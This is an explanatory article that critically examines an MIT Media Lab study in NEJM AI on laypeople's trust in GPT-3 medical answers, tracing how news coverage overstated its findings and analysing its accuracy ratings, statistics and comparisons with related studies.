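# Overtrust in inaccurate AI medical advice: the MIT study in NEJM AI and what it shows

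## What is the MIT study, and what did the January 2026 reports say?

MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* examines how people without medical training judge medical answers from an artificial intelligence (AI) program compared with answers from doctors. The journal NEJM AI published it on 13 May 2025. In January 2026, several news reports presented it as showing that people trust AI's medical advice over doctors' advice, that medical experts do the same, and that people would follow AI's advice even when it is false or dangerous.

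Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wrote the paper with Chethan Sarabu of Stanford Medicine and Guillermo Cecchi of IBM Research. Shekar and Pataranutaporn contributed equally. O'Donnell describes Pataranutaporn in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* as a researcher who studies how humans and AI interact, and the paper belongs more to that field than to clinical medicine.

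In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, the preprint they posted before journal publication, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) point out that hospital systems such as UC San Diego Health and Stanford Health Care had started to use software that answers patients' messages automatically. In an earlier study, experts had judged ChatGPT's replies to patients on an online forum to be of higher quality and more empathetic than doctors' replies. Nobody had asked the public, who would be reading such replies at home without a physician. So the team set out to learn whether laypeople can tell an AI answer from a doctor's, how they rate the two, and whether knowing the source changes the rating.

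The AI answers came from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. Bélisle-Pipon (2024) explains in *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* that an LLM predicts the next word in a sequence from statistical correlations in very large collections of text. This procedure doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true, so an LLM can produce a fluent, plausible but false statement, called a hallucination.

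Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It was a very old model by the time of the January 2026 headlines. The team listed the model's age as the study's first limitation and acknowledged that newer models might make fewer errors. But they expected their findings about readers to apply to newer models too, because those models share GPT-3's basic architecture and training methods and can still produce misinformation. They also found it worrying that even weak answers from an old model had convinced people.

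"Overtrust" in the title means trusting an AI system more than its performance justifies. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, written for the MIT AgeLab, a research group on ageing, Yarza Navarro-Schär describes trust in an AI system as a readiness to depend on it and bear the risk of its errors. Undertrust is the opposite error, in which people avoid a tool that would have helped them. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's performance. A high level of trust is therefore not always a fault, because a very accurate system would deserve it. Establishing overtrust requires knowing both how much people trust the advice and how good the advice is.

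Overreliance is the behaviour of acting on wrong advice that one should have rejected. It often accompanies overtrust, because people who trust a source too much check it less, but either can occur without the other. Someone who believes a chatbot's false reassurance about chest pain, but goes to hospital because a relative insists, has overtrusted the chatbot without overrelying on it. Another person may have real doubts about the same answer and still overrely on it, staying at home because the clinic is closed and they have no other source of advice.

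### Three experiments and a side study

The team collected 150 anonymous questions and physicians' replies from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer the public. One question came from an American football player who wanted to know how to tape his fingers, another from the parent of a three-month-old with a cough. GPT-3 answered the same questions, four practising physicians rated its answers, and the team sorted them into high and low accuracy. The team then selected 90 question-and-answer pairs: 30 with a doctor's answer, 30 with a high-accuracy AI answer and 30 with a low-accuracy one. They recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments, and 294 passed the screening. Each participant read ten pairs picked at random. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and stated how confident they were.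 In the second, they judged whether each answer was valid without being told its source. They then used a Likert scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to rate how trustworthy and complete it was, and whether they would follow it, look for more information or seek medical care. The third experiment repeated these ratings with each answer labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The team assigned the labels at random, so they were often false. In a side study, three of the four physicians who had rated the AI answers also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were whose, while six other physicians rated both kinds without being told the source.

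The team asked participants to imagine asking their doctor the question and receiving the answer on the screen. The participants were not patients asking about their own medical problems.

### From submission to headlines

Shekar and colleagues submitted the paper in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The preprint followed in August 2024 and the journal version in May 2025, almost two years after submission.

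The wording changed between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint's full title says that people overtrust AI answers and "view them to be as valid as doctors", a comparison the published title drops. In both abstracts, the low-accuracy AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers. The preprint's abstract adds "if not more", but the published abstract, which MIT Media Lab reproduces on its project page, omits those words from that sentence. Yarza Navarro-Schär similarly reads the paper as showing that many respondents found AI answers at least as trustworthy as physicians' answers.

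Press coverage shifted from saying that people trust AI as much as doctors to saying that they trust it more. The technology site ZDNET ran an early article on 18 August 2025, which Jikguard reposted as *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025). The article is fairly careful for the most part. It identifies the model as GPT-3, an older model, describes all three experiments, and explains that low-accuracy answers were ones that doctors had judged wrong "or at least possibly inaccurate". Its summary drops that qualification and says laypeople are inclined to trust AI over doctors "even when the advice is wrong". On the side study of physicians, it says that even doctors can be fooled.

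Like many other reports, ZDNET also placed the study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study actually appeared in NEJM AI, a sister journal devoted to AI in medicine that shares the older journal's initials and some of its prestige. ZDNET's date of June makes sense because the paper, which went online in May, belongs to the sixth issue of NEJM AI's second volume.

Two reports from the autumn of 2025 got the journal right. Hedrih (2025) reported in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost, that participants rated the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers similarly. He explained that the abstract's "experts" were the physicians who rated the answers and its "nonexperts" were the online participants. He added his own caution that doctors tend to write on such forums voluntarily, so their replies may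 have been meant as useful help and not as the best or fullest answers they could give.

*MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (DHInsights, 2025) made stronger claims. The article, published on 3 November, opens by reporting that 300 people "consistently" rated AI answers above doctors' answers, even when the AI was incorrect. It describes the low-accuracy answers simply as containing errors or inappropriate recommendations, and attributes the preference to the smooth, authoritative tone of LLM text. The headline closely resembles ZDNET's, including the word "patients" and the phrase about the advice being wrong.

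The January 2026 reports, including a short summary that NewsBytes ran on 25 January, were based on this same paper, not a new experiment. By then, the coverage also included accounts of people who had hurt themselves by following a chatbot's advice. Vice collected several of these accounts and cited Darren Lebl, a doctor at the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York. Lebl had told the *New York Post* that many patients now challenge their doctors with something they got from AI, and that about a quarter of those recommendations are made up. His figure does not come from the Media Lab study.

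### The claims and where they came from

Four claims carry the January story. Most of their wording goes back to a handful of sentences in the published abstract.

1. People trust AI over doctors. In the abstract's first sentence of results, Shekar and colleagues write that participants "demonstrated a preference for AI-generated responses". The same sentence goes on to specify which answers they rated significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete, namely the high-accuracy ones. The low-accuracy answers have the next sentence to themselves, and there the result is that they performed "very similarly to doctors' responses". A reporter who takes the opening clause alone gets a preference for AI in general. One who joins it to the paper's title gets a preference for AI even when it is wrong.

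2. Medical experts and laypeople alike rate AI advice higher. The source is the last sentence of the results: "Both experts and nonexperts exhibited bias", in that they found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' answers. A sentence in the abstract's conclusions points the same way, with experts rating AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. The sentence about bias has a second half, in which both groups still value a doctor's involvement in the delivery of advice. Hedrih and DHInsights both passed that half on to their readers. The short version of the story has no room for it.

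3. Neither laypeople nor experts can tell the two apart. For laypeople this is nearly verbatim, since the abstract has participants who "could not effectively distinguish" AI answers from doctors' answers. For experts the abstract contains no such sentence. The idea was in circulation by August 2025, when ZDNET's article, in the copy at Jikguard, concluded that even doctors cannot tell AI from a human in medical advice. It drew on the side study, where physicians who rated the answers blind gave the two kinds similar marks for accuracy. Those physicians were grading the answers. The guessing task, in which people had to name the source, belonged to the first experiment and its online participants.

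4. People would follow harmful advice. Here the abstract is blunt. Participants showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" in the low-accuracy answers, and to seek medical attention that they did not need. Shekar and colleagues call this reaction problematic, and describe it as comparable with, "if not stronger than", the reaction to doctors' answers. Of the four claims this one comes closest to overreliance, though what Shekar and colleagues recorded was a stated intention: a number from 1 to 5, from someone imagining the illness.

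## How wrong were the "low-accuracy" answers?

The claim that people would follow harmful advice depends on how bad the advice was. Nobody rated any of the answers for harm, and the physicians' ratings support a milder description of the low-accuracy answers than Shekar and colleagues' "potentially harmful". At least 17 of the 30 low-accuracy answers shown to participants came from a middle band, where the usual complaint was probably that the advice was debatable.

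### How the team produced the answers

The 150 HealthTap questions covered six areas of medicine, with 25 questions in each: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnosis and tests, procedures and surgery, medication and treatment, and recovery and wellness. GPT-3 answered each question once. The team used text-davinci-002 with its default settings because they wanted to assess the baseline model.

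One of those settings, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Near 0, the model almost always chooses the most likely word, so the same question gets nearly the same answer every time. At 0.7, the value in this study, a second run could have produced a noticeably better or worse answer. The physicians therefore rated only one of several possible answers to each question, which is weaker evidence of how well GPT-3 could generally answer it.

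Another setting capped each answer at 256 tokens (words or word fragments), which is roughly 190 English words. The cap can't have mattered much, because the AI answers in the experiments averaged only a little over 40 words. That left little room for exceptions or warnings. GPT-3 also had no chance to ask the patient anything, and Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor in a clinic would usually want more context before giving advice.

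### Three possible marks, two classes

Four general physicians from Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, rated the 150 answers, knowing that an AI had written them. That knowledge may have made them stricter, since the physicians who later rated the same answers blind gave higher marks.

Each physician judged whether all the information in an answer was accurate. "Yes" meant that all of it was accurate and up to date. "Maybe" meant that the answer contained information that was "up for debate or is very dependent on the situation". Only "no" meant that the answer included inaccurate information, which could be anything from one wrong detail in an otherwise sensible answer to advice that could kill someone.

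The team counted a yes as 3, a maybe as 2 and a no as 1, then added up the four marks for a total between 4 and 12. It classed answers with 10 or more as high-accuracy and those with 9 or less as low-accuracy.

| Total | Marks that produce it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | four yes | High |
| 11 | three yes, one maybe | High |
| 10 | two yes, two maybe; or three yes, one no | High |
| 9 | one yes, three maybe; or two yes, one maybe, one no | Low |
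| 8 | four maybe; or one yes, two maybe, one no; or two yes, two no | Low |
| 7 or less | every combination includes at least one no | Low |

The cut between 10 and 9 does not separate true answers from false ones. An answer with one yes and three maybes counts as low-accuracy, although none of the four physicians found a mistake in it. An answer with three yeses and a no counts as high-accuracy, although one physician did find a mistake. (The team's written rule contradicts their arithmetic here. It allows no "no" at all in a high-accuracy answer, while the total of 10 lets this one in.)

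Shekar and colleagues list the small number of raters as a limitation, but they don't consider it critical because they reduced the scores to two categories. For answers near the cutoff, though, having two categories makes each physician's opinion matter more. If one physician changes a single "maybe" to a "yes", a total of 9 becomes 10, and the answer moves from the category that supposedly endangers patients to the one the study treats as good advice.

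### How many answers were poor?

Of the 150 answers, 84 (56.0%) were first rated high for accuracy, 53 (35.3%) medium and 13 (8.7%) poor. The team then merged medium and poor into one low-accuracy class of 66 answers (44.0%) and chose 30 of them for the experiments.

The team had only 13 poor answers to choose from, so at least 17 of the 30 low-accuracy answers must have come from the medium band. If the team chose without regard to the bands, about six would have been poor and 24 medium.

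Each participant saw ten answers, of which about three on average were low-accuracy. With six poor answers in the collection, roughly half of the participants would have seen none of them, and even with all 13 included, about a fifth would have seen none. The average rating of "low-accuracy" advice is therefore mainly a rating of medium advice.

One physician, or even two, may have found an error in some of the medium answers, because a total of 8 or 9 can include a "no." Without the individual marks, nobody can tell whether the raters all found an answer debatable or split between approving and rejecting it.

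However, answers that all the physicians rejected must have been rare. For the side study, Shekar and colleagues report separate totals for three of the four physicians, which can range from 3 to 9. The AI answers averaged 7.0, a little better than three maybes, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of 0.90.

That small spread limits how many answers could have received three noes. Such an answer would score 3, which is 4 points below the average, and add 16 to the sum of squared distances from the average. For 150 answers with a standard deviation of 0.90, that sum is about 121. At most seven answers could therefore have scored 3, and only if nearly all the others were close to the average. The true number was probably much lower.

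In their discussion, Shekar and colleagues nevertheless write that people are willing to act on AI advice "even when the AI-generated response includes inaccurate information". That wording nearly matches the rating form's definition of "no", but they apply it to the whole "low-accuracy" group, which may include answers that no rater marked "no".

### Nobody rated harm

Besides accuracy, the physicians rated how difficult each question was, how complete the answer was and how strong a claim it made. The completeness scale let them mark an answer as accurate but incomplete if, for example, GPT-3 suggested a correct treatment but left out the alternatives. With only an accuracy scale, a physician might have hesitated to call that answer accurate.

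The strength scale ran from very passive answers, through neutral ones that offered several options, to very definitive ones that gave a single piece of advice. The physicians' form included a note that an inaccurate answer can still make a strong claim. A false statement is presumably more dangerous in a confident answer than among several cautious suggestions. But the team sorted the answers by accuracy alone, so the low-accuracy class includes both confident and cautious answers.

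None of the scales measured what would happen to a patient who took the advice, and accuracy is a poor substitute. An answer with the wrong year for a vaccine's approval includes inaccurate information but would hurt nobody. An answer about chest pain that never mentions a heart attack could be fatal, even if every sentence in it is true. On this form, the second answer would lose marks for completeness but could still be in the high-accuracy class. So any harmful answers were not necessarily all in the low-accuracy class, the subject of the warning in the abstract.

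The same gap affects the other worrying result in the abstract (reproduced by MIT Media Lab), that participants would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". Shekar and colleagues asked participants only whether they would seek medical attention after receiving the response. A yes is incorrect only if the patient in the question didn't need care, and no physician judged that for the 150 questions. Shekar and colleagues therefore inferred both "potentially harmful" and "unnecessary" from the accuracy class.

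Shekar and colleagues could have rated harm separately. In December 2022, about six months before they submitted their paper, Singhal, Azizi, Tu and colleagues (2022) had proposed in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that people rate a model's medical answers on several separate axes, including factuality and possible harm. Shekar and colleagues cite that work. In a later contest, described in the Penn State news article *Calling Doctor GPT*, nine board-certified physicians judged the accuracy of chatbot answers and also how harmful they might be, on a six-point scale from very low to very high.

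### What the printed examples look like

The preprint includes a few of GPT-3's answers beside the HealthTap doctors' replies but doesn't mark which class each answer fell in. The examples give some idea of GPT-3's mistakes.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, treated with a tube between the ribs to draw out the air. Lung reduction surgery is for emphysema, a chronic lung disease with a similar name. GPT-3 answered in one sentence that the surgery might improve the condition, but that this was "not guaranteed".

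If the doctor was right, GPT-3's answer is misleading. A physician rating its accuracy could defend a "no", because the operation doesn't treat the condition, or a "maybe", because GPT-3 had only called an improvement possible. The harm is just as hard to judge. Nobody can have lung surgery without a surgeon, who would notice the confusion. The more serious danger is that a patient with a collapsed lung might not learn that it needed treatment, because GPT-3 never mentioned a collapsed lung. The accuracy rating need not reflect that omission, which is a failure of completeness.

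The American football player who wanted to protect his hands got advice he could follow at home. GPT-3 suggested taping his fingers together so that they couldn't move independently, and taping his palms to prevent bruising. The doctor described taping a finger to its neighbour as something to do for an injured finger, and warned that tape that rolls into a tight ring can cut off the circulation. GPT-3 gave no such warning. Whether a player should tape healthy fingers together at all is debatable. The likely harm is a numb finger until he cuts the tape off, although ignoring the numbness for long enough could cause a real injury.

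Two other examples show why a willingness to follow the advice, or to seek care, is not necessarily a mistake:

- Someone asked whether medical marijuana would interact badly with an elderly person's pacemaker and two drugs, lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. GPT-3 answered that there was little research and recommended consulting a healthcare provider. The doctor also knew of no trial data, but was more discouraging and saw no basis for believing the combination healthy. A participant who agreed to follow GPT-3's advice here would have been agreeing to ask a professional first.
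- A 17-year-old with constant headaches, four years after a traumatic brain injury, asked how to diagnose occipital neuralgia, a kind of nerve pain at the back of the head. GPT-3 answered that no single test was definitive and listed a medical history, an examination, scans and nerve tests. The doctor told her to see a primary care physician or a paediatric neurologist. Anyone who read GPT-3's answer and then wanted medical attention would have reached the same conclusion as the doctor.

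The question about following advice also fits the headache answer poorly, because GPT-3 described how doctors make the diagnosis and didn't tell the patient to do anything. The lung surgery answer contains no instruction either. A participant who gave such an answer 4 out of 5 for "would you follow the advice" may only have meant that it sounded reasonable.

These examples can't show how bad the 30 low-accuracy answers were, because any of the examples may have come from the high-accuracy class. Shekar and colleagues wrote that they would post the raw data on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the repository mitmedialab/LLM-MedQA. The most useful data would be the text of the 30 answers with each physician's marks, so that other physicians could judge what a patient would risk by following each answer.

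### Can debatable advice still mislead a patient?

Shekar and colleagues have good reason to worry about answers that are not plainly false. Many people will ask an LLM when no doctor is available to check the reply. If they rely too heavily on an answer that is false or merely incomplete, they may get the wrong treatment, or the right one too late. The team cites a study by Perlis in which an LLM chose the next antidepressant for patients with major depression. The model seemed to apply several of psychiatrists' rules of thumb, but it recommended less suitable drugs often enough that Perlis considered its routine use without expert supervision a serious risk.

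The definition of "maybe" strengthens their case. Advice that is "very dependent on the situation" is right for some patients and wrong for others, and a layperson often doesn't know which facts about their own situation matter. For example, advice to keep moving and wait a few weeks is fine for most people with back pain, but it could lead to permanent damage in someone who is also losing feeling in their legs. A physician who saw only the question and the answer might fairly mark that advice "maybe", while a doctor in a clinic would ask about the legs.

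This is a good reason to keep the word "potentially" in "potentially harmful", but a weaker reason to apply the phrase to low-accuracy answers in particular. A high-accuracy answer could have two "maybe" ratings, so it could depend on the patient's situation in the same way. The HealthTap doctors, too, were giving a single reply to a stranger they had not examined.

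## Did people trust the weaker answers as much as the good ones?

On average, participants trusted the low-accuracy AI answers slightly less than the high-accuracy ones and slightly more than the doctors' answers. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish that people can't tell good AI advice from bad, and most of the low-accuracy answers were probably only debatable.

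### How the team collected and compared the ratings

Shekar and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for payment. They accepted fluent English speakers over 18, aimed for equal numbers of men and women, and excluded anyone who didn't finish or failed an attention check. That left 98 people in Experiment 1 and 96 in Experiment 2. Each answer received roughly 8 to 12 ratings, and each of the three classes of answer received about 300.

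Those 300 ratings are not independent, because one participant may give high marks to everything, and one answer may be so clear that everybody likes it. The team therefore used mixed-effects models to compare the three classes while allowing for differences between participants and between question-and-answer pairs. These differences accounted for about 40% of the variation in the trust ratings of Experiment 2. More participants would have helped only up to a point, because each class contained just 30 answers and a few unusual ones could shift its average.

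Each p-value below is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the classes didn't really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

### Experiment 1: guessing the source

Participants named the right source for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, about what random guessing would produce. They would have done better by answering "AI" every time, because GPT-3 had written 60 of the 90 answers, though presumably they didn't know that.

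Participants were still fairly confident in their guesses, averaging close to 4 out of 5 for every class of answer, whether they guessed right or wrong. For the low-accuracy AI answers, average confidence was 3.94 after a right guess and 4.02 after a wrong one.

People have done better in other studies. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, showed 252 people in the UK three pieces of advice each, on either diabetes or back pain. Verified medical professionals on Reddit had written some of the advice, and GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, had written the rest. Participants who read about diabetes correctly identified who wrote an average of 1.42 of the 3 pieces (47%), and those who read about back pain averaged 2.02 (67%). A short training exercise made no detectable difference, and neither did having had the condition or lived with someone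 who had it.

The participants' comments suggest why the topic mattered. Twenty-nine people remarked on the emotion in GPT-3.5's diabetes advice, while only one did so for back pain. Many seem to have taken warmth as a sign of a human author, which misled them when the AI's advice was warm. Shulman and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Nov and others, in which people correctly identified about 65% of both chatbot and human replies to health questions. The 50% in Experiment 1 therefore applies to GPT-3's short answers and HealthTap's forum posts, and other material could give a different figure.

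Recognising that an AI wrote something is also a different skill from recognising bad advice. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish students to rate the credibility of a dialogue about exercise and mental health, written by GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students who recognised that an AI was involved gave it an average of 4.11, practically the same as the 4.18 from those who thought they were reading a conversation between two people.

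So Experiment 1 can't show that people trust bad advice, but it does show that someone who wanted to be more careful with AI would not have known which answers came from it.

### Experiment 2: rating the answers

In Experiment 2, participants rated the answers without knowing their source. In the table, the "valid" row gives the share of "yes" responses, and the other rows give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the p-value for any difference among the three classes.

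| Participants' judgement | Doctor | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.011 |
| I understand the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 | <0.001 |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 0.006 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 0.005 |
| I would search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 0.094 |
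| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 0.26 |

People have drawn three claims from these numbers, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Participants rated the good AI answers higher than the doctors' answers for validity (p = 0.011), trust (p = 0.005) and completeness (p = 0.004), and found them much easier to understand. But how likely they said they were to follow the advice or seek care did not differ significantly.

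**Weaker AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers.** This is fair if it means only that the team found no significant difference in validity (p = 0.28), trust (p = 0.16) or completeness (p = 0.18). The averages favoured the AI on all three measures. A heading in the preprint calls the low-accuracy answers "more trustworthy", but the text below it acknowledges that their lead was not significant. Headlines about people preferring AI's advice even when it is wrong overstate the result in the same way.

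The evidence that **people can't tell good AI answers from weak ones** is much poorer. Participants rated the good answers higher on average on all three scales, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trust and 0.18 for completeness). Hedrih overstated the difference at PsyPost when he reported that participants had rated the good AI answers "significantly" above both the weak AI answers and the doctors' answers. Only the lead over the doctors' answers was significant.

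The difference in validity ratings between good and weak AI answers was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. The team made three comparisons on each scale, and making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. They therefore used a standard correction that multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three and the middle one by two. Without it, the p-value for this difference would have been 0.06 instead of 0.12. The correction is good practice, but a result this close to the threshold is hardly evidence that no difference exists.

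The trust ratings are equally inconclusive. Participants rated the good AI answers 0.20 points higher than the weak ones. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well), calculated from the p-value, runs from slightly below zero to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. Participants rated the good AI answers 0.41 points higher than the doctors' answers, which the team described as a preference. They may have preferred good AI answers to weak ones just as strongly as they preferred them to doctors' answers, or they may have had no preference between good and weak ones.

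Thirty answers per class are far too few to show that people trust both kinds of AI answer equally. To show that, the team would have had to decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, perhaps 0.1 points, and then rule out anything larger.

The abstract's "high tendency to follow" harmful advice is based on the figure of 3.85 for the low-accuracy answers, which is a little below plain agreement and between the figures for the doctors' answers and the good AI answers. After reading the low-accuracy answers, participants also leaned towards searching for more information (3.88) and seeking medical attention (3.66), so being willing to follow an answer evidently didn't mean relying on it alone.

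### Poor judgement or a habit of saying yes?

Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. They may have seen no difference between good and weak answers, or they may have seen one but accepted almost everything anyway. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can be used to tell these two explanations apart.

Suppose every answer gives the reader some impression of how sound it is. The impressions from weak answers form a bell curve, and those from good answers form a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression is above a certain threshold. The reader's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of answer apart, while one with a d′ of 3 would rarely confuse them.

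The acceptance rates from Experiment 2 are enough for a rough calculation:

- Participants accepted 95% of the good answers. In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so that is where the threshold was relative to the good answers.
- They accepted 87% of the weak answers, which puts the threshold 1.126 standard deviations below the average for those.
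- The difference between these two distances is the sensitivity: d′ = 1.645 − 1.126 ≈ 0.52.
- The lean towards one verdict is the negative of their average: c = −(1.645 + 1.126) / 2 ≈ −1.39. A value of 0 would mean no lean, and a negative value means a lean towards "valid".

A sensitivity of 0.52 is low but above zero. Someone with this sensitivity who saw a good answer and a weak one side by side would pick the good one about 64% of the time. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the same person would accept 60% of the good answers and 40% of the weak ones. The participants accepted 87% of the weak ones, so much of their apparent gullibility comes from their readiness to say yes.

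Participants also readily accepted the doctors' answers, calling 81% of them valid, so this readiness wasn't specific to AI. It may also have been reasonable. Someone who was equally poor at telling good answers from bad, believed that two-thirds of the answers were sound, and considered accepting a bad answer as serious as rejecting a good one would expect to make the fewest mistakes with almost exactly the threshold participants used. A patient has reason to be stricter, since acting on bad advice can do more damage than ignoring good advice. The question "Is this a valid response?" may also have encouraged a yes, because some participants may have taken "valid" to mean a sensible reply, whether or not every detail was right.

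### How far to trust this calculation

The figure of 0.52 is only an illustration. It pools everybody's judgements, which tends to understate their sensitivity when people have different thresholds. Given the uncertainty in the validity ratings, the true figure could also be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

A more serious problem is that the calculation counts every "valid" for a low-accuracy answer as a mistake, although many of those answers were only debatable. This could hide a real ability to spot the poor ones. Suppose that six of the 30 low-accuracy answers were poor, which is about what a random choice would have produced, and that participants accepted the other 24 as often as they accepted the good answers. To bring the overall rate down to 87%, they must then have accepted the six poor answers only 55% of the time:

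(0.87 × 30 − 0.95 × 24) / 6 = 0.55

In that case their sensitivity to poor answers would be about 1.5, three times the pooled figure. If all 13 of the poor answers that GPT-3 produced were in the set, the same reasoning gives an acceptance rate of 77% and a sensitivity of about 0.9. Participants may also have been equally bad at spotting poor and debatable answers. The published averages fit all of these possibilities. The team could find out which is right by calculating separate acceptance rates for the poor and the debatable answers from its raw data.

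### Do people notice clearer errors?

Two experiments from 2026 used advice that was more plainly wrong, and in both of them people noticed.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten answers were accurate and five were inaccurate. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 11% to 36% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale.

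The averages were 75% for the accurate answers and 23% for the inaccurate ones. The same calculation as before gives a sensitivity of about 1.4, with almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers. These people were far better at telling good advice from bad than the MIT participants seem to have been, and they didn't accept nearly everything.

They also had an easier task. For each health problem they saw three answers in a fixed order, with the inaccurate one in the middle, so they always read accurate advice on the same problem first. They could also choose a neutral rating when they were unsure, which the yes-or-no question in the MIT study didn't allow. Even so, 36% believed the inaccurate answer about the headache with disturbed vision, and 27% believed the one about chest pain, which can be an emergency. These were the highest shares for any of the inaccurate answers. Denecke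 and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician to check.

Rządeczka and colleagues gave three groups of students dialogues about exercise and mental health that differed only in the quality of the science. The first group's dialogue was accurate. The second group's included claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can fully replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third group's included the claim that contracting muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways. The average credibility ratings were 5.30, 3.73 and 3.36 out of 7, respectively.

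Students rated the milder pseudoscience about 1.25 standard deviations lower than the accurate dialogue. In the MIT study, the difference in trust between good and weak AI answers was about 0.2. But the students did not rate the invented physics significantly lower than the milder claims, so they were better at noticing that something was wrong than at judging how wrong it was. Each group read only one dialogue, so some of the difference could come from the particular texts.

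These results make it unlikely that people accept whatever a chatbot tells them about health. The MIT participants had much less to help them judge the answers. Each answer they read was about 40 words long and covered an unfamiliar problem, they had no better answer to compare it with, and its flaw was often one that physicians might dispute.

### Were the doctors' answers a fair comparison?

The doctors' answers came from volunteers on a free public forum with limited space, and few doctors would write to their own patients this way. One doctor told a user on HealthTap (2019) that "Room for a response is limited", and another post on HealthTap (2019) mentions "the limited space available".

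The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40. These differences were not significant, so length can't explain why participants preferred the AI answers.

Clarity is a more plausible explanation. Answers on HealthTap open with a short headline and a colon, and the headline often runs straight into the text. In the preprint's examples, the doctor's advice to the football player begins "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways", and the reply about marijuana and pacemakers begins "2 difficulties with: this question". The doctor who answered the 17-year-old with headaches first copied her whole question. If participants saw the answers in this form, some of the doctors' replies must have looked as if nobody had proofread them.

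Shekar and colleagues argue that language can't have biased the comparison, because a computer analysis found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or readability. But their readability score is based on the length of words and sentences, so it wouldn't detect a headline in the wrong place. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97, compared with 4.58 for the good AI answers and 4.48 for the weak ones. Those gaps are larger than any of the gaps in trust. People may well have trusted the doctors' answers less because they found them harder to follow, so the lower trust may reflect the writing more than the medicine.

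The selection of answers also favoured the high-accuracy AI class. The team chose those answers because physicians had approved of them, but didn't filter the doctors' answers in the same way. A fairer comparison would include GPT-3's good and weak answers in the proportions it produced them, 56% to 44%. The average trust rating for AI is then 4.17, against 3.85 for the doctors, which reduces the AI's lead from 0.41 to 0.32 points.

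Other researchers have also found that people like AI answers, but mostly on measures other than trust. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, only two of which looked at trust. In five out of six direct comparisons, raters found the LLM's answers significantly more empathetic than the physicians'. In one large study, raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic but only 4.6% of the physicians', which were also forum posts, from Reddit's AskDocs. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* replicated that study with an added question about trust, and it also used AskDocs.

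The preference in the MIT study is therefore probably real, but it is for a tidy AI paragraph over a volunteer's hurried post. It is weak evidence of how people would weigh a chatbot's advice against advice from their own doctor, who knows their history and can explain anything they don't understand.

### Different questions for each class

GPT-3 answered each question only once, so its high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers belong to different questions. The preprint also describes the doctors' set as 30 "distinct pairs", which suggests that this set used a third group of questions, but the wording is ambiguous.

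This makes every comparison in the table harder to interpret. GPT-3 may have done worse on complicated questions, and people may be more cautious about any answer to a complicated question. If so, part of the small gap between good and weak AI answers is due to the questions, and participants were even worse at judging the answers than they appear. Differences between the questions could equally have hidden some of their skill. Participants understood the questions about equally well in all three classes, which is reassuring, but an easily understood question can still be hard to answer.

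The problem is worst for the question about seeking medical attention. Someone with constant headaches after a brain injury has more reason to see a doctor than someone who wants to tape his fingers, whatever answer each gets. The slightly higher figure for the low-accuracy answers may only mean that the patients in those questions were sicker.

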